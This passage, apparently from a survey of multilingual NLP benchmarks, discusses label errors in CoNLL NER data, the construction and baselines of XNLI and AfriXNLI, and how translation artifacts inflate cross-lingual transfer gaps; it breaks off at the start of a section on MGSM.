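Some labels are wrong, and most of the work on finding these errors has gone into the English data. For *CrossWeigh* (2019), annotators rechecked the English test set and corrected 186 sentences, or 5.4%. In *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus* (2020), Reiss, Xu and colleagues used trained models to flag suspicious labels in the whole English collection, then checked them by hand. They corrected 3.8% of the labels overall and 7.5% in the test set. In *CleanCoNLL* (2023), Rücker and Akbik linked names to their Wikipedia pages, which exposed errors such as the company William Hill labelled as a person. They changed 7.0% of all labels and 9.4% in the test set.

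Some of the corrections behind these figures changed the labelling rules instead of fixing mistakes. Under the original rules, "Japan" is a location even when it means the football team, whereas a local club named after its city is an organisation. Reiss and colleagues labelled both as organisations. Rueda and colleagues kept the original rules and still corrected 457 labels in the test set. Some of the errors they found came from faulty sentence breaks. For example, one break separates "National Basketball" from "Association", so the full name can't be labelled.

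Perfect labels may not exist, since *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) reports that 2.34% of names remain ambiguous in Rücker and Akbik's version. *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) reports similar problems in OntoNotes, with corrections to nearly 10% of its sentences.

Wrong labels can hide differences between methods. Rücker and Akbik examined 100 supposed errors by a strong model on the original data and found that in 47 of them the model was right and the label wrong. With their corrected labels, the number fell to 6. They also trained and tested four systems on both versions. On the original data the scores ran from 92.8 to 93.9, a spread of about one point. On the corrected data they ran from 94.2 to 97.1, a spread of nearly three. The test had become easier, and the gap between methods had grown, which is the opposite of what one would expect if difficulty were what separates methods.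 (The training labels had improved too, so the cleaner test set may not deserve all the credit.)

Consistent annotation errors can also make transfer look worse than it is. The English data contains fixtures such as "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", in which the annotators labelled the second team as a location. There are 41 of these in the test set, and the training set has the same kind of error. A model trained on the English data can learn this pattern, but one trained on Dutch can't, so it loses points for reasons unrelated to how well it handles English.

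The other three languages have had less attention, although most transfer experiments test on them. Tjong Kim Sang mentioned errors in the 2002 training data that lowered the score of a simple baseline, which looked up names from the training set, from 62.5 to 35.9 in Spanish and from 57.6 to 53.1 in Dutch. For German, *NoiseBench* treats the 2006 labels as correct but notes that nobody has verified them as thoroughly as Rücker and Akbik verified the English ones.

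### Newer benchmarks and language models

Apart from WikiANN, which XTREME uses, the most direct successor to the CoNLL datasets is Universal NER (named entity recognition), a volunteer project. *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which has 30 datasets in 22 languages. It uses one set of guidelines for all languages and drops the miscellaneous type. It also has a parallel test set of 1,000 sentences for ten of the languages.

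Even so, the annotators didn't mark the same names in every language. The number of names marked in each parallel sentence is similar across the European languages, but Indonesian, Korean and Chinese match them less closely, and the Japanese version has many additional locations. Organisations are particularly difficult. "The White House" is an organisation when it announces a policy and a location when it hosts a meeting. Agreement between two annotators of the Korean test set was only 0.44 on organisations, compared with 0.95 on persons.

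Blevins and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R Large on seven of the languages, one at a time. Transfer between European languages usually gave an F1 above 0.60, while scores in Japanese and Korean were lower. The pattern matches the 2019 results, though the model was stronger and the labels more consistent.

They also gave three language models from 2025 the human annotators' guidelines. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average F1, 0.497, ahead of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Agreement between human annotators averaged 0.741. The models' mistakes differed by language. In the English parallel set, people marked 682 names and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262, probably because it included general references to organisations. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30% to 60% fewer names than people did.

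These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The researchers chose the three models partly for their low cost and deliberately did not try to improve the prompt. Scores were also low because labels had to match a particular set of rules exactly, and the models missed some of those rules. For example, a model that can correctly describe the White House can still give it the wrong label.

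Small encoders remain competitive on this task. In *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?*, Golde, Haller and Akbik (2026) compared design choices for such encoders and used the best ones to build a model called Otter. Its F1 was 1.4 points below that of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, and 5.4 points below that of Gemma3-27B. Otter is about 90 times smaller and runs at least ten times faster.

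## XNLI: judging whether one sentence follows from another

A classifier can often sort a news story from a few words, and a capital letter can help it find a name. Natural language inference requires a comparison between two sentences. Given one sentence, the premise, a model has to decide how a second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to it. XNLI, the Cross-lingual Natural Language Inference corpus, sets this task in 15 languages. Here are three of the examples that Conneau and colleagues give, with the Russian and Swahili translated:

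| Premise | Hypothesis | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| You don't have to stay there. | You can leave. | Entailment |
| We have been doing this for 85 years. (Russian) | We have only just started doing this. | Contradiction |
| It is a plastic weapon that fires bullets. (Swahili) | It lasts longer than a metal weapon. | Neutral |

In an entailment, anyone who accepts the premise must also accept the hypothesis. In a contradiction, the two can't both be true. The Swahili pair is neutral because the premise leaves open how long the weapon lasts. Topic doesn't help distinguish the three, since all three kinds of hypothesis usually stay on the subject of their premise.

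### Making the pairs

Models learn the task from MultiNLI, an earlier English collection that covers ten kinds of text. MultiNLI's test set was private, so Conneau and colleagues made a new one:

1. They took 250 sentences from each of MultiNLI's ten sources. Nine come from a corpus of American English that includes telephone calls, letters, government documents and articles from *Slate*. The tenth is the 1922 novel *Captain Blood*.
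2. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, one for each answer. This gave 750 pairs per source and 7,500 in all.
3. Four other workers labelled each pair, and the majority of the five votes (theirs and the writer's) became its label.
4. Professional translators put the sentences into 14 other languages, with each pair keeping its English label.

At least three of the five votes agreed on 93% of the pairs. Conneau and colleagues kept the other 7% but marked them as lacking a consensus.

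The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately. A translator who saw both might turn "He liked it" into "He liked the film", adding information that the English hypothesis doesn't contain.

Conneau and colleagues could instead have asked speakers of each language to write their own hypotheses. But people might follow the same instructions differently in different languages, and the test sets would then not be parallel. Translation also allows mixed pairs, such as an Arabic premise with a French hypothesis. There are more than 1.5 million such combinations, though Conneau and colleagues don't test any. But translation misses differences between cultures, as they acknowledge.

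### Checking the copied labels

Copying a label to a translated pair only works if the translation preserves the relation between the two sentences. Conneau and colleagues found a Chinese pair in which it didn't. In English, "upright" followed from "standing". In the Chinese translation, "upright" became "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing". The pair is still labelled as an entailment, so a model that correctly predicts contradiction is marked wrong.

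To check how often translation changes the relation between two sentences, Conneau and colleagues had two bilingual annotators relabel 100 English and 100 French pairs. The annotators recovered the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French. The French pairs weren't translations of the English ones, so the annotators couldn't use the English originals to label them. Conneau and colleagues concluded that translation had preserved the relation overall.

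A sample of 100 pairs per language can rule out severe damage, but not much else. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two figures is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}+\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{100}} \approx 0.10,$$

or about 10 points. The true figure for French could be 12 points below the English one or 8 points above it. Establishing a real two-point loss this way would take about 2,600 pairs per language, slightly more than the whole development set.

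A small sample can also miss rare faults. If 1% of the translated pairs had the wrong label, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them more than a third of the time. Yet 1% of the full test set is 50 pairs, enough to change a score by a point. French is also one of the easier languages to translate into, so the check is weak evidence about the Swahili or Urdu translations.

Small samples make model scores unstable too. In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026) scored two models on random subsets of AfriXNLI, an extension of XNLI to African languages. Accuracy varied most across subsets of 50 to 100 pairs and settled at about 300 pairs, the minimum they recommend. Even 300 may be too few, because each language has only 600 test pairs, so large subsets share many of the same pairs and are bound to give similar scores.

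### The 2018 baselines

Conneau and colleagues tried both ways of using machine translation, and two kinds of encoder that they had aligned across languages. Their main network was a BiLSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions and condenses it into one vector. The simpler alternative averages the word vectors. These are the accuracies, with the better of two BiLSTM versions:

| | English | French | Swahili | Urdu |
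|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate-test | 73.7 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| Translate-train | 73.7 | 68.3 | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Aligned BiLSTM encoders | 73.7 | 67.7 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Aligned word averages | 64.5 | 60.3 | 50.4 | 52.2 |

Translate-test came first in all 14 target languages. Conneau and colleagues attribute this partly to data, because their production translation systems were trained on far more text than they had for aligning the encoders. For most languages they aligned the encoders on 500,000 to 2 million translated sentence pairs, but they had only 64,000 for Urdu and 42,000 for Swahili. The aligned BiLSTM was furthest behind translate-test in Swahili, by 6.1 points. The comparison therefore doesn't show that translation would do better if both methods had the same data.

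Differences in data can't explain why translate-test also beat translate-train, because both used the same kind of translation system. One possible reason is that the translate-test classifier learned from the original English, while the translate-train classifier learned from machine translations, including their errors, and was then tested on human translations.

The aligned BiLSTM wasn't strictly zero-shot, because Conneau and colleagues chose the model for each language on labelled development pairs in that language.

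Languages with lower scores did not consistently have larger gaps between methods. Translate-test scored lower in Urdu than in Swahili, but it led the aligned BiLSTM by only 0.9 points in Urdu. Its lead was 0.1 points in Hindi, where both methods scored about 64%, and 2.7 points in French, where both scored higher.

In English, averaged word vectors scored 9.2 points lower than the BiLSTM. The BiLSTM stayed ahead even when Conneau and colleagues fine-tuned the word vectors on MultiNLI. On MLDoc, by contrast, word embeddings beat a sentence encoder in English and in most zero-shot tests. The encoders were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that inference depends more than document classification does on how words combine.

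### Aligning two encoders

Conneau and colleagues first trained an English encoder and classifier on MultiNLI, then froze both. They aligned a new encoder for each other language by training it to imitate the English one, using translated sentence pairs but no inference labels.

Let $x$ be the English encoder's vector for a sentence, and $y$ the new encoder's vector for its translation. Let $x_c$ and $y_c$ be the vectors of unrelated sentences, picked at random, in English and in the other language. Training minimises the alignment loss

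$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(x,y) = \text{dist}(x,y) - \lambda\big(\text{dist}(x_c,y) + \text{dist}(x,y_c)\big),$$

where dist is the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. The first term pulls a sentence towards its translation, and the part in brackets pushes unrelated sentences apart. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push.

The best value found for $\lambda$ was 0.25. If the new encoder moved all its vectors a long distance $R$ away from the English ones, the first term would grow by about $R$ and the subtracted part by about $2\lambda R$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the loss would rise by about $R/2$, so training discourages the move. With $\lambda$ above 0.5, the loss would fall, so training would push the encoder's vectors further from the English ones.

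They also tried a ranking loss, which only requires a translation to be closer than unrelated sentences by a fixed margin, but it gave very poor results. With a margin of 1, a French sentence could lie 5 units from its English translation and still satisfy the loss, as long as the unrelated sentences were 8 units away. At 5 units, the French sentence is too far from its translation for the English classifier to handle it reliably.

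The gains in accuracy seem to have come mostly from bringing translations close together. In French, Arabic and Urdu, accuracy rose as the alignment loss fell, although the Urdu encoder overfitted somewhat to its 64,000 sentence pairs. Removing the term that pushes mismatched sentences apart made little difference, with the largest change being 1.6 points in Chinese.

### Guessing from the hypothesis alone

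The crowdworkers left clues to the labels in the hypotheses they wrote. To contradict "The museum opens on Sundays", for example, a worker can write "The museum never opens on Sundays". Conneau and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the hypotheses was associated with each label. In every language, a translation of "no", "not" or "never" was one of the two words most strongly associated with contradiction. Such clues can mislead. "You can't visit on Mondays" contains a negation but follows from "The museum is closed on Mondays".

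In an earlier study of English inference data, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 53%, compared with 33% for guessing, which is what someone would score on average by knowing 30% of the answers and guessing the rest. Conneau and colleagues expected XNLI to be no easier to exploit, but they didn't run the test.

The 53% is a better baseline than chance (33%) for judging low scores. In 2018, word averages scored 50.4% in Swahili and 52.2% in Urdu. Those scores are well above chance, but they aren't evidence that the classifier compared the two sentences.

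These clues may also transfer between languages. If an encoder places Swahili negation near English negation, a classifier that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction can use that shortcut in Swahili too. Its Swahili score would then partly measure how well the shortcut transfers. Testing a hypothesis-only classifier in each language would show how much of the score such clues could explain.

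Machine translation can also drop negation. In *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave three translation models pairs of opposite English statements, such as one saying that a refrigerator causes ham to cook and one saying that it doesn't. The models produced the same Swahili for both statements in 63, 113 and 67 of 710 pairs, compared with at most 5 in Spanish. In translate-train, such an error can turn a contradiction into an entailment that is still labelled a contradiction. These errors are probably rarer in ordinary sentences, because the test statements were artificial and many had underscores between words. In a second run without underscores, one model's identical outputs among the affected pairs fell from 63 to 31, though Wang and Hu had also changed another setting.

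### Scores since 2018

The table compares the 2018 aligned BiLSTM with two later models that also learned the task in English. The figures for mmBERT-small, a 2025 encoder, come from *ModernELECTRA*. Those for Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, come from *Language Fusion for Parameter-Efficient Cross-lingual Transfer* (2025).

| | English | French | Swahili | Urdu | Average of 14 target languages | Transfer gap |
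|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned BiLSTM (2018) | 73.7 | 67.7 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 65.0 | 8.7 |
| mmBERT-small | 85.7 | 79.1 | 62.7 | 62.6 | 72.8 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.1 | 85.5 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 80.5 | 12.6 |

The newer models are better in every column except the transfer gap, which has grown since 2018 because English improved more than the other languages. Part of the reason may be that the BiLSTM used translated sentence pairs and target-language development data. Gemma's lead over mmBERT-small is 7.4 points in English, 6.4 in French, 8.7 in Urdu and 11.3 in Swahili, so here the gap between methods is larger in the lower-scoring languages.

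The small encoder that *ModernELECTRA* presents scores 84.7% in English but 33.9% in Thai, which is chance. Its pretraining data included no Thai.

Gemma's 93% in English is also above the bilingual annotators' 85%. The annotators had no training for the task, while fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples teaches a model how crowdworkers separate "neutral" from the other answers. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that Gemma understands English better than the annotators do.

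Models without that training can score far lower. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (Elshabrawy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on XNLI after training them on a mixture of other tasks. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 41.7% and Qwen2 72B 42.1%, while mDeBERTa, an encoder with 276 million parameters, reached 47.8%. A nine-billion-parameter model trained on this task scores almost twice as high as the 70-billion-parameter models without that training. The low scores probably have more to do with the labels and format than with understanding the sentences.

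Prompts can make up for some of this by explaining the labels. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a prompt that defines a neutral hypothesis as one that "might be true or false" and includes six worked examples.

Published XNLI scores for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, but on knowledge and mathematics rather than XNLI. The closest evidence comes from HebNLI, an inference dataset translated into Hebrew. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Google's open model Gemma 4 31B reached an F1 score of 86.3, averaged over the three labels, without training on the task. Larger models would probably do at least as well on XNLI's better-resourced languages.

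The same paper shows that the meaning of "neutral" can depend on the dataset. After training on HebNLI, Gemma 4 31B and two similar models mislabeled 59% to 75% of the neutral pairs in a native Hebrew collection as contradictions. Before training, they made this mistake on only 2% to 3%.

### AfriXNLI

AfriXNLI is the XNLI extension used most often in the 2025 and 2026 work described here. To create it, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024), in *IrokoBench*, had professionals translate part of XNLI into 15 African languages, in addition to XNLI's existing Swahili. Each language has 450 development pairs and 600 test pairs, drawn equally from XNLI's ten sources. The translators for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked from French text that was itself a translation.

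| | English | French | Swahili | Average of 16 African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 89.2 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 64.3 |
| AfroXLMR-76L, fine-tuned in English | 88.2 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 65.7 |

AfroXLMR-76L is a version of XLM-R with extra pretraining on African languages. It has 559 million parameters and matched the best prompted model of its time.

The Lingala scores look wrong. Adelani and colleagues report results by language for five models, and all five scored between 32% and 34% in Lingala. Translating the test into English didn't help. But GPT-4o could evidently read Lingala, since it got 61% on multiple-choice questions in Lingala about school and professional subjects, and AfroXLMR-76L had Lingala in its pretraining data. The most likely explanation is a fault in the Lingala test data, such as labels attached to the wrong pairs. Leaving Lingala out raises GPT-4o's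 average across the African languages from 64.3% to 66.4%.

Scores on AfriXNLI vary with the set-up as much as those on XNLI. Gemma 2 27B's average over the African languages ranged from 33.4% to 40.3% depending on how the prompt was worded. In *AfriqueLLM* (2026), Gemma 3 12B was given five worked examples and scored 58.1% in English and an average of 41.4% in the African languages. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) uses AfriXNLI to test text embeddings, and Google's Gemini embedding model averages 75.3 over nine languages. That score isn't comparable with the others, because an embedding model produces vectors instead of choosing among three answers.

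Some high scores may come from training on the test data. Ogunade (2026) found in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* that 1,047 of AfriXNLI's 1,050 English pairs appear word for word in XNLI. A widely used version of XLM-R Large, fine-tuned on inference data in 15 languages, got 100% on the English test pairs and 97.8% on the Swahili ones, but averaged 52.3% in the 15 languages that AfriXNLI added. Ogunade suspects that the model was trained on the XNLI test set, but its documentation doesn't list which parts of the data its makers used.

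The evidence is firmer for a version of mDeBERTa that, according to its documentation, was trained on XNLI's development set. In Swahili, it scored 99.3% on the development pairs and 74.2% on the test pairs. Its average in the 15 added languages was 54.5%, close to that of XLM-R Large, but the two models did well in different languages. XLM-R Large scored 14.5 points higher in Amharic, and mDeBERTa scored 22 points higher in Igbo.

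## How much of the XNLI gap comes from translation

The XNLI pairs were written in English and translated into 14 other languages, so a model may score lower in German because the text is German or because it is a translation. Translation artifacts are features of translated text that change a score for reasons other than the language. If they lower scores by several points, XNLI makes transfer look worse than it is.

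### Word overlap and back-translated training

XNLI's translators translated premises and hypotheses separately, which can change how many words the two sentences share. In an invented example, the premise is "The firm hired twenty workers last spring" and the hypothesis is "The firm hired workers", whose four words all appear in the premise. One translator might render the premise as "Das Unternehmen stellte letztes Frühjahr zwanzig Arbeitskräfte ein", and another might render the hypothesis as "Die Firma hat Arbeiter eingestellt". Both translations are correct and the hypothesis still follows, but the German sentences have no words in common. Models trained on English inference data tend to answer "entailment" when two sentences share many words, so they are more likely to get the German pair wrong.

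Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, tested this by making the training data more like the test data. They translated every English training sentence into Spanish or Finnish by machine, and then back into English. Premises and hypotheses again went through separately, so their wording drifted apart, while the labels and the number of examples stayed the same. They also tried stopping halfway and training on the machine-translated Finnish. These are XLM-R's accuracies on the XNLI development set, averaged over five training runs:

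| Training data | English | Average of 14 target languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.4 | 80.4 | 10.0 |
| English, translated to Spanish and back | 90.2 | 82.6 | 7.6 |
| English, translated to Finnish and back | 89.5 | 82.7 | 6.8 |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 90.2 | 82.9 | 7.3 |

XNLI has no Finnish test set, yet training on data machine-translated into Finnish gave better scores in all 14 target languages than training on the original English. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that translate-train beats zero-shot transfer mainly because the training text is translated, not because it is in the target language.

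The effect was larger for translate-test, where people translated the test text first and a machine then translated it again. The accuracy of RoBERTa, an English-only model, rose from 77.7% to 82.3% when its training data had also been translated into Finnish and back into English.

The models' predictions support the explanation about word overlap. Each of the three labels is correct for a third of the pairs. After training on original English, XLM-R predicted "entailment" for 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0% of the translated ones, where it predicted "neutral" too often. After training on English translated into Finnish and back, it predicted "entailment" for 33.1% of the translated pairs. Forcing the first model to predict each label equally often raised its average by 1.4 points, compared with 0.1 for the second. This adjustment requires knowing the correct proportions, so it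 helps diagnose the problem but isn't a fair way to score a model.

Training on back-translated data made XLM-R better at some kinds of inference and worse at others. Its accuracy rose from 67.3% to 76.7% on English test items designed to mislead models through word overlap, but fell from 78.4% to 60.6% on items that depend on recognising opposites.

### A test set written in Spanish

Training on back-translated data helped XLM-R only on translated text, so it did not simply produce a better model. Artetxe and colleagues tested this by taking premises from Spanish websites and asking native speakers to write the hypotheses. Professional translators then put the resulting 2,490 pairs into English. The new training data raised XLM-R's score on the English translations from 77.5% to between 78.3% and 78.8%, but the score on the original Spanish hardly changed from 81.0%.

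XLM-R's scores on this set reverse the usual transfer gap. After training on original English, the model did 3.5 points better in Spanish than in English. On XNLI, where the Spanish is the translation, it did 5.0 points worse in Spanish. Suppose that reading a translation costs $t$ points and reading Spanish instead of English costs $l$ points. Then

$$t + l = 5.0 \quad\text{and}\quad t - l = 3.5,$$

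which gives $t = 4.25$ and $l = 0.75$. On this estimate, translation causes most of the Spanish gap on XNLI. The calculation assumes that translation costs the same in both directions and on both test sets, which may be wrong, since the new pairs come from different sources and are harder. Spanish is also an easy case, because it is fairly close to English and XLM-R saw a lot of it in pretraining.

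Artetxe and colleagues conclude that XNLI overstates the transfer gap, and that switching from original to translated text can matter much more than switching languages. The first claim is well supported. The second fits Spanish better than the average across languages, where about 7 of the original 10 points remain after training on back-translated text. This training is only a partial remedy, though, because it can help a model handle inconsistent wording but can't correct a pair whose meaning changed in translation.

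### Human translations against machine translations

In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) changed the test data as well. They ran the original English pairs through Google Translate and compared XLM-R's scores on the results with its scores on XNLI's human translations. They then translated the machine-translated pairs back into English for a further test. The table shows how many points each score falls below the same model's score on the original English test set.

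| Test text | Training text | Average | French | Urdu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | Original English | 9.4 | 5.8 | 15.3 | 16.6 |
| Human translation | Back-translated English | 7.5 | 4.7 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| Machine translation | Back-translated English | 4.5 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| Machine translation, returned to English | Back-translated English | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

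Agrawal and colleagues report that the transfer gap falls from 7 points to 2.7, which corresponds to the second and fourth rows. But the model reads English in the fourth row, so the 2.7 points measure the accuracy lost in a round trip through machine translation, not a transfer gap. The third row is a better measure of the transfer gap because the model still has to read the target language. The average gap in that row is 4.5 points.

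Urdu and Swahili stood out in the original comparison, with gains of more than 10 points each between the second and fourth rows. In the third row, where Google's translation replaced the human one, the Urdu score rose by 7.3 points, more than twice the average gain of 3.0. The Swahili score rose by 4.2, about as much as the scores for Hindi and Chinese. Most of the Swahili gain came in the last step, when the text was translated back into English. Google's Swahili must have kept most of the meaning, or the English made from it wouldn't have scored so well. XLM-R's weakness in Swahili therefore seems to explain much of the Swahili gap, while faulty translations explain more of the Urdu one.

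Some of the errors in the Urdu translation are easy to see. In one pair, the translator turned "a pretty scary day" into "a beautiful day". The hypothesis, "It was a relaxing day", contradicts the English premise but not the Urdu one.

To find out how common such cases are, Agrawal and colleagues had native speakers relabel 200 pairs in each of three languages. The new labels matched the originals for 90.5% of the English pairs, 66.5% of the Hindi and 60% of the Urdu. Conneau and colleagues found a much smaller loss in French, but that evidently doesn't hold for every language. With Google's translations, the labels matched for 80% of the Hindi pairs and 71% of the Urdu.

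Translation errors probably don't explain all of this disagreement. XLM-R matched the original labels on 75.6% of the human-translated Urdu pairs, well above the annotators' 60%. If 40% of the labels were wrong, a model that understood the Urdu would rarely match so many of them. The annotators may also have drawn the line between "neutral" and the other labels differently. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which extends XNLI to Burmese, reports a similar check that found only slightly more label change than the French one.

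Together, the two changes lower XLM-R's average gap from 9.4 points to 4.5, so translation may account for about half of it. The share is nearly three-fifths in Urdu and under two-fifths in Swahili. This estimate is rough and could be too low or too high. Google's translations still contain errors, so correcting them might shrink the gap further. They are also more literal than human translations, which may make them easier than ordinary Urdu or Swahili for a model trained on English. The estimate also applies only to XLM-R. Wrong labels lower any accurate model's score, but a newer model may rely less on word overlap.

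### Dividing the gap into sources

The rest of the gap also has more than one cause. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) divided the losses in cross-lingual transfer into five sources and estimated each one by changing the training and test data separately.

Let $a(x,y)$ be the accuracy of a multilingual model trained on text $x$ and tested on text $y$. Each text can be original English ($s$), a machine translation into the target language ($t$), or that translation translated back into English ($b$). Let $a_{\text{mono}}$ be the accuracy of a comparable English-only model.

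| Source of loss | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Source-language quality | The multilingual model is weaker in English than an English-only model | $a_{\text{mono}}(s,s) - a(s,s)$ |
| Target-language quality | The model is weaker in the target language than in English, even when trained in it | $a(s,s) - a(t,t) - \text{information lost}$ |
| Misalignment | What the model learned in English doesn't fully apply in the target language | $a(t,t) - a(s,t) - \text{shift}$ |
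| Information lost | Machine translation removes or distorts something the task needs | $\tfrac{1}{2}[a(s,s) - a(b,b)]$ |
| Shift | Machine-translated text differs in style from the training text | $\tfrac{1}{2}[a(b,b) - a(s,b)]$ |

Artetxe and colleagues halve the last two estimates because a round trip uses machine translation twice, and they assume each translation causes half the loss. They subtract these losses from the second and third estimates because the target-language text in those experiments is machine-translated.

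As an invented example, suppose the English-only model scores 91, and the multilingual one scores $a(s,s)=89$, $a(b,b)=87$, $a(s,b)=85$, $a(t,t)=83$ and $a(s,t)=80$. Then 1 point is lost to missing information, 1 to the shift, 2 to source-language quality, 5 to target-language quality and 2 to misalignment. These losses add up to 11, the difference between the English-only model's 91 and the multilingual model's 80 in the target language.

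Zero-shot transfer loses accuracy to misalignment and to poor source-language and target-language quality, while translate-test loses it to poor source-language quality and shift. Translate-train avoids misalignment because the model trains and tests in the same language, but both quality losses and shift still affect it. A single model's transfer gap doesn't include the loss from source-language quality, since that loss already lowers the model's English score.

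Artetxe and colleagues made these estimates for six tasks and 15 target languages, from German and Dutch to Oromo and Uyghur. Both kinds of quality loss mattered most in tasks that need common sense or factual knowledge, such as choosing the right ending for a story or answering science questions. They barely affected predictions of a reviewer's star rating. Target-language quality was far worse in languages with little training data. Misalignment was relatively small in most tasks, so the main problem was the model's limited ability in the target language. Machine translation hurt the science questions most, which contain technical terms and short answer options that are hard to translate without context.

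These differences help explain why no single method is best for every task. On story endings, RoBERTa with an improved form of translate-test scored 91.2%, while XLM-R with zero-shot transfer scored 84.6%. On star ratings, translate-test scored slightly lower, at 59.1% against 60.6%. The advantage of translate-test is a stronger English model, which helps little with star ratings because model quality hardly matters for that task.

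The shift was larger on XNLI than on any other task, which fits the 2020 experiments. A related test gives more direct evidence about the effect of translating premises and hypotheses separately. Artetxe and colleagues adapted a translation system to the style of the XNLI data, and RoBERTa scored 80.8% on its translations. The score rose to 83.8% when they adapted the system to translate each premise and hypothesis together.

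We still can't tell from the five estimates how much of XNLI's published gap comes from its human translations. The estimates use the English test items and machine translations of them, so they don't include any mismatch between XNLI's English text and its human translations. Artetxe and colleagues list this mismatch as another source of loss but don't estimate it, because they would need original and translated test data for every task.

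### The audits of 2026

Newer multilingual benchmarks often rely on machine translation alone. EU20 is a suite of five English benchmarks that the commercial service DeepL translated into 20 European languages. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) used three language models to mark translation errors in EU20, and counted an item as clean if at least two models marked none.

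| Dataset | Task | Clean items |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 72.6% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that test truthfulness | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 19.3% |

Translation quality varied much more between datasets than between languages. HellaSwag's answer options are often sentence fragments, which DeepL translated badly. For 327 of the 10,042 original items, at least one translation had an empty answer option. Most of the errors of meaning in HellaSwag were serious.

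An audit like this can show which datasets need checking first, but its error rates depend on the judges. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) later compared language models with professional linguists on 225 EU20 items. The three original judges agreed poorly with the linguists about where the errors were (F1 of 0.13 to 0.23), while GPT-5.2 reached 0.55. Human annotators don't agree closely on this task either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 of at most 0.51 between them on a different dataset.

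A stricter judge also finds more errors. GPT-5.2 found at least one translation error in 63% of a sample from ARC, MMLU and GSM8K, although the original judges had passed more than half of the items in each dataset. Human reviewers can be stricter still. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that they accepted only 20% of a sample from a machine-translated Icelandic version of ARC.

The later EU20 study also measured how errors relate to scores. Thellmann and colleagues used 651 translated items and eight language models, and fitted the equation

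$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + b_1 E + b_2 F + b_3 K.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a model answers the translated item correctly. $E$ is 1 if the translation contains an error, $F$ is 1 if the English original had a fault, and $K$ is 1 if the model answers the English original correctly. The term $c$ adjusts for the language, dataset and model. Each weight $b$ measures how strongly its factor is associated with correct or incorrect answers when the other factors stay the same.

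A translation error was associated with a drop of 5.6 to 7.5 points in the chance of a correct answer, depending on the judge. Among items that the model solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, 63% of cases had errors and the drop on those cases was 6.8 points, which amounts to about 4.3 points of accuracy overall.

When Thellmann and colleagues predicted what each of the eight models would score without translation errors, the ranking stayed almost the same. The errors therefore seem to inflate transfer gaps more than they distort the gaps between methods, at least among these models.

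The study doesn't prove that the errors caused the lower scores, because a long or unusual sentence may be harder both for DeepL to translate and for a model to understand in Latvian. Checking whether the model answered the English version correctly only partly rules this out, since two items can be equally easy in English but not in Latvian. Researchers could test this more firmly by correcting the translations and running the same models again.

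Translation can also make a test easier. According to *Recovered in Translation* (2026), translating a question and its answer options separately can reveal the right answer through grammatical gender. If the question ends in a feminine adjective and only one option is a feminine noun, a model can choose that option from its gender alone.

In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) tried to separate such helpful clues from harmful errors in Chinese versions of English benchmarks. They had a language model rewrite translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content. Once they left out a model whose answers were often unreadable, accuracy rose by about 10 points on the questions with the most leftover English phrasing and not at all on those with the least. In that sample, awkward phrasing seems to have lowered scores more than it raised them. The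 average effects in their other tests were small and uncertain, so no fixed correction would suit every translated benchmark.

### Gaps that remain after correction

MGSM is a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, corrected the dataset and ran the same models on both versions. One German question asked how many girls were in the scouts, but the English version asked how many girls were not.

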